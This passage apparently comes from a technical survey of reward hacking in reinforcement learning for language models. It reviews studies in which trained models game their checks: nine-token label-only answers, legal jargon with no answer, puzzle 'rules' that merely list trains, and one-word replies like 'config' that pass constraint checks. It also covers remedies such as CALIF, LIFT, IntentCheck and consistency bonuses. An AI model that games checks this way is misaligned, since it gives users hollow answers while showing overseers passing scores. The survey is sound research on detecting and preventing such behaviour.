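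However, format rewards don't always damage accuracy. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several larger models with a reward of 1 for a properly formatted mathematical answer and 0 otherwise, and compared this with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition and benchmark problems.

| Model | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward |
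|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (further trained on math) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points with the format reward and 16.4 with the correctness reward. The two runs were almost level for the first 15 steps, then the format-only run stopped improving. For the Llama and Mathstral models, the format reward produced about half the gain that the correctness reward did.

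Xin and colleagues conclude that these models already knew the mathematics and needed only to present it properly. That fits the theory and may also explain the difference from the smaller experiment, because the result depends on how good the well-formatted outputs were at the start. The models in the table were mostly base models with math training whose unformatted outputs rambled or lost the answer. Their well-formatted outputs were probably better than average, so producing more of them meant more correct answers. This link between format and correctness comes from the starting model, and the format reward does nothing to preserve it.

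Rewarding a model for a correct label and the required format can also lead it to drop its written reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained to pick the better of two research ideas. Close to step 24,000, its responses grew very long and its reward dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and the label, and the reward recovered. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. Whether it was depends on what the developers wanted, because the short answers picked the right idea about as often as the long ones had. If they wanted the written reasoning too, the flaw was in the reward, which didn't require it.

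Models don't always exploit a reward that is easy to exploit. An automated search for reward functions in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selected one that gives a reward of 3.0 for at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contain, so a model could earn it with three lines of filler. On 1,319 math problems, the trained model wrote an average of 6.1 lines, about twice what the reward required. Correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a higher share of lines with arithmetic (63% against 51%). Padding would probably have produced the opposite pattern, though the researchers note that their check can't exclude subtler tricks.

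### Legal language without an answer

MoralReason's penalty of −3 for an unclear decision guards against a failure that Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately produced in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Each feature's score was the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded the starting model's average, capped at three. The scores were weighted 1.0 for citations, 0.7 for jargon and 0.3 for length. The prompt asked the model to give its answer on the last line, but the reward ignored that line.

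| Measured on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers among those | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The trained model rarely gave any answer, so it rarely gave a wrong one. The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, but the training program capped responses at 256 tokens. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, and many were cut off before the answer, which belonged at the end. Of the three features, length had the smallest weight but changed the most relative to its normal variation.

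Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under this reward. The proof assumes that a response can be equally long and full of jargon with or without an answer. But under that assumption, a long response that ends with an answer earns the same reward as one that doesn't. Never answering beats only policies that sometimes give short answers, so the token limit probably caused most of the missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned not to commit to an answer or simply ran out of room, and that a test with a higher limit would show which. It is also unclear how much legal ability the model kept, because the 65.7% is based on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set the model answered only five questions and got one right.

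They also tried a rule that checks whether citations look plausible, for example whether the volume and page numbers fall within the range of a known series of law reports. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's responses passed this structural check. Checking whether the cases exist would require a database of real cases.

### Labels in place of a rule

A verifier can check every label correctly and still accept an output that misses the point of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so matching it against a reference string doesn't work. The usual verifier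 instead applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that it produces the right labels. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

Helff and colleagues devised Isomorphic Perturbation Testing to catch such shortcuts. The model solves the puzzle once, and the verifier checks its output on both the original puzzle and a copy in which every train and car has a new name but colours and other attributes stay the same. A real rule works on both, so an output that passes only on the original counts as a shortcut.

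For example, a puzzle might have two trains. Train0 is eastbound and has a red car called car0. Train1 is westbound and has a blue car called car1. In the copy, the trains become t1 and t2 and the cars become c1 and c2.

| Output | Original puzzle | Renamed copy |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| Train0 is eastbound | Pass | Fail, because it doesn't cover t1 |
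| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | Pass | Fail, because no train has car0 |

The output in the last row is a list written as a rule. GPT-5 produced a longer version that named one specific car after another. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training encourages models to conceal shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote its list as a rule because it was prompted to give one.

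The evaluation tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. Accuracy in the table counts only rules that also pass on the renamed copy.

| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts, 250 hardest | Accuracy, 250 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
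| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano used a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, or 74%. A verifier that checked only the original labels would have measured the model's accuracy on these puzzles as about 77% instead of 3%.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. None of the models they class as trained without it, including Ministral-3 and GPT-4o, took any shortcuts, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The open OLMo models are better evidence. OLMo-3.1 had more of the same kind of training than OLMo-3 and took shortcuts, though only 13, while OLMo-3 took none.

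The team's later and larger table, the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, weakens the general claim. OpenAI's o3 Mini took 140 shortcuts, but GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 took none, and most other reasoning models took few or none. The number of shortcuts also doesn't always rise with reasoning effort. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS 120B took 4 at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high. Reinforcement learning may be necessary for shortcuts to appear, but it clearly isn't enough by itself. Differences between the companies' training verifiers could explain the results, but the companies haven't published enough detail to check.

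A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. One copy was rewarded for its answers on the original puzzles and the other for its answers on renamed ones. In the run that used the original puzzles for reward, scores on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the originals kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the run that used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the verifier, so the label check caused the shortcuts, at least in this one model and kind of puzzle.

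For half of the run, the exploitable verifier looked as good as the strict one, so a team that stopped at step 200 would have found nothing wrong. The strict verifier also has a gap, because renaming doesn't change the attributes. A model could describe each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and shapes, and join the descriptions with "or". That output would pass both checks, even though it would still be a list of trains, as it was when the model used names.

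## Training on constraints that a program can check

Sometimes the user wants a surface marker. A shop owner may need a product description that mentions a keyword three times, and an editor may need a summary of under 100 words. Such prompts combine a request with constraints on the form of the answer. A program can check many of these constraints exactly, but it usually can't check whether the answer fulfils the request.

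*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from constraints that a program can check. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. It leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard for judging them is unclear. The strict score requires the response to pass exactly as written. The loose score also accepts a response that passes once the program has removed its bold and italic marks, its first line or its last line. The loose score therefore accepts an email that ends with the right sentence in bold, but it can also accept an answer that exceeds a word limit until the program deletes a line.

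Models soon did well on IFEval, and some with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had fitted their models to its 25 constraints. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

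### From benchmark to reward

A function that scores a benchmark can also supply a reward for training. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a final stage of training, and Pyatkin and colleagues adapted it to constraints and called this IF-RLVR. They took requests from a public dataset and added up to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints that the response satisfies, and the model is trained on it with GRPO.

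The method works partly because models can already satisfy many constraints some of the time, so training has successes to reinforce. *VerIF* (2025) found that two models' pass rates on IFEval were over 20% higher with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one. Developers still use such checks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes 14,000 prompts with constraints that Python code can verify.

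Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that training on these constraints can lead a model to neglect the task itself. One of their prompts asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model's response just repeats the required keywords in bold, without any calculation.

To counter this, they added a learned reward model that scores general quality. A response that earns some constraint reward gains 1 if its quality score is above 7, about average for that reward model, and loses 0.5 otherwise. The table compares the two rewards on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare answers to general prompts.

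| Benchmark | Before training | Constraint checks only | Checks and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The reward model recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2. Pyatkin and colleagues describe instruction following as slightly lower, but about three quarters of the gain on IFBench disappeared. The two runs differed in length and batch settings, so the reward model may not account for the whole drop. The combined reward also ranks answers oddly. If a satisfied constraint is worth 1, a good answer that satisfies it earns 2, a useless answer that satisfies it earns 0.5, and a good answer that narrowly misses it earns 0.

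### High scores for nearly empty answers

The problem also appears in frontier models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave several of them the IFBench prompts with and without the constraints. They measured constraint satisfaction with the benchmark's loose check. To measure response quality, they had three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate each response from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request alone, then averaged the ratings.

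DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request for an explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The constraint check gave this response full credit, but the judges gave it 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, would count the response as a success because it assesses instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores.

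All the models gave good answers without constraints. Adding constraints lowered their quality scores, and the models that satisfied the most constraints tended to lose the most quality. But this pattern isn't necessarily a sign of reward hacking, because a model that ignores a constraint can write its usual answer and keep its quality score. Some constraints would also make any writer's answer worse, such as one from Pyatkin and colleagues that requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The difficulty of the constraint is less likely to account for DeepSeek's answer, since an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

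Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of checkpoints from the open OLMo 3 family. The first checkpoint in each pair had finished direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses, and the second had also gone through RLVR. In all three pairs, the second checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. The RLVR stage covered other tasks too, so the constraint checks may not be the only cause. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes a separate model trained by reinforcement learning on precise instruction following alone, which would allow a cleaner test of the checks' effect.

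### What the checks do in training

For a controlled comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and the Tülu 3 model with 8 billion. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The IF-RLVR reward was the share of constraints that a response satisfied, and the KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001.

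Across the five settings, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on the 10-point scale. Quality fell in every setting. GPT-5.6 Sol alone gave these ratings.

One test prompt asks what a Python function does and forbids using any word more than five times. Before training, the model wrote a short, accurate description that satisfied the constraint and scored 7 for quality. After IF-RLVR, it answered with the single word "config", which also satisfied the constraint but scored 1 for quality.

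Training could not improve the pass result on that prompt, because the original answer had already passed. To see how general this was, Yoon and colleagues separated the prompts by outcome. Where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. Some of that drop may be unavoidable when an answer has to obey a difficult constraint. But quality also fell by 1.26 points where the answers passed both before and after training, even though the earlier answers' scores already reflected any loss from obeying the constraint.

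According to the formula for the optimal policy, one-word answers should have stayed as rare among passing answers as they were at the start. Shared weights may explain why they didn't, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. A very short answer can satisfy limits on repetition, commas and length at once, so giving very short answers earns reward on many prompts, not just one.

### The term missing from the reward

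Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Write x for the request, c for the constraints and y for a response. The probability of the response, given both the request and the constraints, is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response. The best response is therefore the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the response satisfies the constraints, which the program checks. The second measures how likely the response is as an answer to the request without the constraints. IF-RLVR rewards only the first. The answer "config" gets a perfect score on the first term but is a very unlikely reply to someone asking what a function does.

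The KL penalty resembles the second term, but it compares the policy with the starting model on the full prompt, including the constraints. Strengthening it didn't help much either. With a penalty 50 times as strong, the 1.7-billion-parameter model without reasoning kept its original quality of 3.98, but its constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, so it had learned almost nothing.

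The obvious remedy is to reward the missing term directly. Yoon and colleagues estimate it with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, which reads the request without the constraints and then assigns a probability to each token of the response in turn. The measure is the average log-probability per token:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Here |y| is the number of tokens and yₜ is the token at position t. The starting model's constrained responses averaged −1.50, a typical token probability of about 22% (exp(−1.50) ≈ 0.22).

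They then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) for any response that satisfied at least one constraint. The average log-probability rose to −0.68, a typical token probability of about 51%, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, which raises the average because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Responses more than tripled in length, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

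### A bonus between two bounds

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest possible one. Before training, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. The frozen model then computes the likelihood of each response given the request without the constraints. The constrained response's likelihood sets the lower bound ℓ₀, and the unconstrained response's sets the upper bound ℓ₁. During training, the reward for a new response depends on where its likelihood falls relative to these bounds.

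| Likelihood of the new response | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Constraint reward only | It may answer the request less well than the starting model did under the same constraints |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Constraint reward, plus 0.1 if that reward is above zero | It resembles a normal answer to the request |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | It is more predictable than a natural answer, which may mean repetition |

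If the bounds are reversed, no response gets the bonus. Responses up to ℓ₁ keep their constraint reward, and the rest get 0.

One request is to explain relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. This example assumes likelihood bounds of −1.25 and −0.60. The IF-RLVR model's response contains one sentence on the topic and a remark that every sentence ends with an emoji. Its likelihood is −5.05, below the lower bound, so it earns 1 if it satisfies the constraint. The CALIF model's response is a full explanation with a likelihood of −0.84, which is within the bounds, and would earn 1.1. A response that repeated one phrase and reached −0.30, above the upper bound, would earn nothing.

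An empty answer that satisfies the constraint thus earns 1 out of a possible 1.1. Even this small difference can matter when all eight responses in a group satisfy the constraint. If only one of them falls between the bounds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 however small the bonus is, as with the single keyword in MoralReason. This may be why CALIF preserved quality at every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.0. The bonus can't help as much in mixed groups, where an empty answer that satisfies the constraint still scores higher than a good one that doesn't.

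The table shows what each part of the design contributes, again for the 1.7-billion-parameter model without reasoning.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
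| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, even very unlikely responses qualify for the bonus, and the result is as bad as having no bonus. Without the upper bound, responses grow longer and more predictable, and quality falls by about half a point.

Length alone can't explain the LLM judge's quality scores, because the table shows that the judge gave its lowest average to the longest responses. A judge that simply favoured long answers would have exaggerated the harm done by IF-RLVR, which cut the average length by more than two thirds.

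Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and quality from 4.51 to 4.59. It kept about 43% of IF-RLVR's gain on constraints without the loss of quality. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred CALIF's response 1,065 times out of 1,500 and IF-RLVR's 222 times. The rest were ties, including cases where the judge's preference changed when the responses were reordered.

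Better evidence comes from three benchmarks that use LLM judges to grade answers on a wider range of requirements, including whether the answer is useful. In 45 comparisons, each covering one model on one measure, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 and IF-RLVR beat it in only 14. IF-RLVR beat CALIF in four, all on a measure of output format, which is close to what the training checks reward.

Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood bonus with one from an LLM judge. The Tülu model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge scored higher on quality than the one trained with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but satisfied fewer constraints (26.89 against 29.78). The larger Qwen3 model with reasoning showed the same trade-off. CALIF needs no judge, only the two responses written in advance and at most one extra pass through the frozen model for each new response.

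The method's weakness is that likelihood doesn't measure truth, so a fluent but false explanation, like the one in the security policy example, could fall well within the bounds. The method also relies on the starting model answering the request well without constraints, so it offers little protection on tasks where that model is usually wrong.

### Constraints on single sections

A different approach is to reward the content of the answer. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) began by measuring what happens without a content reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the constraint training set released by Pyatkin and colleagues. A response earned 1 if it satisfied every constraint and 1/256 otherwise.

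| Training step | Median length of answer | Responses under 30 words that scored 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 words | Not reported |
| 180 | 28.5 words | 28.5% |
| 390 | 18 words | 38% |

The reward had reached its maximum by step 180, but the answers kept getting shorter. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model's complete response was "China", which earned full reward.

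In their replacement, LIFT-Train, the model must write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline to follow. Each constraint is scoped, meaning it applies to only one section. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the section on history must describe how the tournament began, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Code counts the uses of the word and checks the language. An LLM judge reads only that section and decides whether it covers the required content. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score, and the other constraints share the remaining 90%.

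Goldstein and colleagues write that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful content would score close to zero. Their formula allows a higher score, because the 90% includes constraints checked by code as well as those checked by the judge. If a task has equal numbers of both, a response that follows the outline and passes every coded constraint earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, even if it fails every constraint the judge checks. But covering the content can add another 0.45, whereas under IFTrain's reward, improving on the response "China" would add nothing.

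That was enough to prevent the collapse in training. Median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. Length is a weak comparison here because LIFT-Train asks for whole documents. Training on a version without outlines, which is closer in style to IFTrain, also avoided the collapse, though its topics still differed from IFTrain's.

IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16.0 points but lowered scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which test broader instructions, by 1.8 and 0.8 points. LIFT-Train raised the three scores by 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points. The evidence that LIFT-Train prevents empty answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves instruction following in general. Criteria written by experts may transfer better, but they take more work to write. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on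 about 900 examples with such criteria raised its AdvancedIF score by 8.4 points.

Scoping also helps the judge catch violations. Goldstein and colleagues collected human labels for 305 constraint-response pairs, 78 of which were violations. When the judge read the original prompt and the whole document, it accepted 68 of the 78 violations. When it read only the relevant passage, it accepted 45. That is still an FPR of 58%, so a policy that learned which violations the judge misses could earn a lot of undeserved reward.

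### Intent checks and trip wires

In CALIF and LIFT-Train, an answer that games the constraints still earns partial reward. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) removed that reward. In its example, a prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as a pattern. A model can pass the check by copying the pattern instead of inventing a title.

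Their remedy, IntentCheck, gives an LLM judge the response and a version of the instruction without its strict constraints. The judge answers yes only if the response completely fulfils the instruction's purpose. The final reward is 1 if the judge says yes and the response passes every other check. Otherwise it is 0, as it is for the copied placeholder.

An all-or-nothing reward can leave GRPO with many groups in which every response fails. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by filtering prompts by difficulty. A model attempted each prompt eight times while another process added constraints, and they kept only the prompts it passed on one to four attempts. After they removed mathematics, code and reasoning tasks, 3,625 training prompts remained.

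They also wanted to measure cheating separately from the reward, so they wrote a set of trap instructions, which they call trip wires. Each comes with patterns that identify known tricks. The patterns cover copied placeholders, dummy list entries, pointless repetition such as "p p p", and section markers copied without any content. The Macro Hack Rate (MHR) is the share of trap instructions on which the model uses at least one trick:

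MHR = (1/|T|) × Σ h(I), summed over every instruction I in T

T is the set of trap instructions, and h(I) is 1 if the model's response to I matches one or more of the patterns for I, and 0 otherwise. A model whose responses match on 3 of 20 instructions therefore has an MHR of 15%. The result is never used in the reward, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to avoid detection.

Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck lowered the MHR from 14.53% to 7.60%. With only scripts as the reward, the MHR climbed as high as 65.74% during training, and it stayed high when they added a KL penalty without IntentCheck. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the MHR almost as much as a 32-billion-parameter one. However, when the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own outputs, its average on general benchmarks fell from 66.95 to 64.70, while the larger judge left that average roughly unchanged.

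On IFEval, by contrast, a model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0%, while the best model trained with it scored 87.43%. One response from a run without IntentCheck shows how a model can earn such scores. The prompt asked for the sentiment of a restaurant review, in capitals and with at least two italic passages. The model wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY".

Trip wires catch only tricks someone has already described. The one-word answers "config" and "China" contain no copied placeholders or repetition, so patterns of these four kinds would probably miss them. A model could lower its MHR by switching from copied placeholders to very short answers, even if it fulfilled no more requests than before.

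## Testing whether the content agrees with the label

A consistency test compares two parts of the same output, so unlike a set of trip wires, it needs no list of known tricks. Some developers turn such a test into a consistency reward, which they give when a model's label or answer agrees with the content that should support it. Most of the measurements come from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before a final answer. Here the answer serves as the label, and an ordinary correctness reward checks only the answer.

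### How often reasoning and answers disagree

In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about videos. Each video shows someone partway through a task, such as cooking, and the model has to pick the next action. GRPO with a reward for correct answers raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.3% on the questions most like the training data. But GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning supported the chosen answer in only 57.9% of responses. In one response, the model proposed moving a golf ball to the tee in its reasoning but answered "hit ball with club".

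*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a similar model's reasoning agreed with its answer before and after GRPO. Agreement fell from 85.2% to 81.3% of responses on MathVista, a set of visual math problems, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a set of video questions. Human experts checked 50 responses from each set and found drops of 6 and 4 points, or three responses and two. GRPO therefore probably made the mismatch slightly worse here.

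They also examined Video-R1, another model trained with GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong answer, while 2.5% reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. A correctness reward already penalises responses with wrong answers, but GRPO applies the penalty to the whole output, so it also makes the sound reasoning less likely.

The most careful audit is in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2026). It covers four trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text-only mathematics. The researchers chose 100 problems that all four models had answered correctly, hid which model had written each solution, and had the reasoning labelled by hand. For the model trained with ordinary GRPO, 32% of the correct answers had spurious reasoning, meaning that it contained an uncorrected error or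 gave too little support for the answer. In one such solution, the model correctly found that the minimum of an expression was 64, then made a mistake while rechecking. The recheck gave 203.5, which the model wrote was "way less than 64", but its final answer was still 64.

"Spurious" covers more than mismatch, because an argument can contain an arithmetic slip and still lead to its stated answer. The audit also has no figure for the model before training, so it can't show whether GRPO introduced these errors or failed to remove them.

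### A theorem in favour of answer-only rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that under two assumptions, GRPO with a reward for the answer alone improves reasoning. Let p be the probability that the policy writes sound reasoning for a given prompt, α the probability of a correct answer after sound reasoning, and β the probability of a correct answer after flawed reasoning (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). The theorem assumes, first, that α is greater than β and, second, that the group's rewards vary and the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable.

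A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. Sound reasoning earns α on average and flawed reasoning earns β. With σ for the standard deviation, their expected advantages are

sound reasoning: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: (β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, the first line is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. Suppose half of the policy's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time while flawed ones reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the expected advantage is +0.61 for sound reasoning and −0.61 for flawed reasoning.

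This result also holds for small groups, such as groups of eight. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and a correct answer always gets a higher advantage than a wrong one, so sound reasoning is still favored on average.

The assumption about α and β matters much more, and whether it holds depends on the task. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so flawed reasoning rarely reaches it by luck. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two labels. If a model picks its label from the question alone, with no influence from its explanation, α equals β and both expected advantages are zero. The self-contradicting answers in earlier sections were produced this way. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce flawed reasoning.

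Even where the assumption holds, the theorem compares all sound solutions with all flawed ones. The reward doesn't distinguish between correct answers, so in the example each one gets an advantage of +0.82, whatever its reasoning. At the start, 45% of all solutions are sound and correct, and 15% are flawed and correct. The optimal policy preserves that 3:1 ratio as wrong answers disappear. Sound reasoning therefore rises from 50% to 75% of solutions, as the theorem predicts. A quarter of the correct answers still have flawed reasoning, so the theorem is compatible with the 32% in the audit.

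The experiments in the same paper are consistent with this. They compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and count an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and a judge model with 8 billion parameters also approves the reasoning. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts each model had, up to 1,024. When only the answer had to be correct, the original model caught up, often through flawed reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on a third set that included many physics problems.

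In a training run by Wen and colleagues, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, and a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. They expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between α and β. But on questions where every answer is correct, β has risen to 1, and the reward can no longer improve the reasoning.

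### Scoring how well the reasoning predicts the answer

GRPO-CARE adds a bonus for reasoning that makes the answer predictable. Its calculation for each group has four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses, and a rule checks each answer.
2. The correct responses go forward to the consistency test.
3. A reference model receives the question, the video and a response's reasoning. The program records the average probability that this model assigns to the tokens of the response's answer, and treats anything above 0.95 as 0.95.
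4. The program averages these probabilities over the correct responses and subtracts 0.01. Each response that reaches this threshold gets a bonus of 0.5.

The reference model is a slow-moving average of the policy. Every ten steps, its weights become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the policy's. There is no KL penalty, because Chen and colleagues argue that it discourages the model from changing its reasoning, which is usually much longer than the answer.

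Suppose that four of eight responses are correct and the reference model gives their answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The cap lowers 0.99 to 0.95, so the average is 0.7125 and the threshold is 0.7025. The two above the threshold earn 1.5, the other two correct responses earn 1 and the four wrong ones earn 0. Their advantages are +1.35, +0.58 and −0.96 respectively, so training still reinforces the correct answers with poor support, but less strongly. If all eight responses were correct and half earned the bonus, the other half would get an advantage of −1.

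The table compares this method with several alternatives on the same video questions.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar setting | Accuracy, new tasks and settings | Reasoning supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to likelihood | 56.6% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the reference model reaches the right answer from the reasoning | 55.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
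| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

Removing the KL penalty accounts for 12.1 of the 24.5 points that GRPO-CARE gained in consistency, so the bonus accounts for about half. The most consistent model came from a version in which the reference model writes a new answer from the policy's reasoning. That model wasn't the most accurate, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the extra sampling.

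Son and colleagues later applied GRPO-CARE to text-only mathematics and included it in their audit. The share of solutions with spurious reasoning fell from 32% to 27%, and average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.5% to 50.1% in a single run. These gains are much smaller than those on video questions, perhaps partly because the audit measured whether the reasoning was sound, while GPT-4.1 had judged only whether it supported the answer.

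The threshold is also relative, which creates a loophole. If a group has only one correct response, the average is that response's own score, so it always passes the threshold of the average minus 0.01 and gets the bonus, however badly its reasoning supports the answer. Reasoning that ends with "so the answer is C" also makes C easy to predict, even if everything before it pointed to B.

### Answering again with shuffled options

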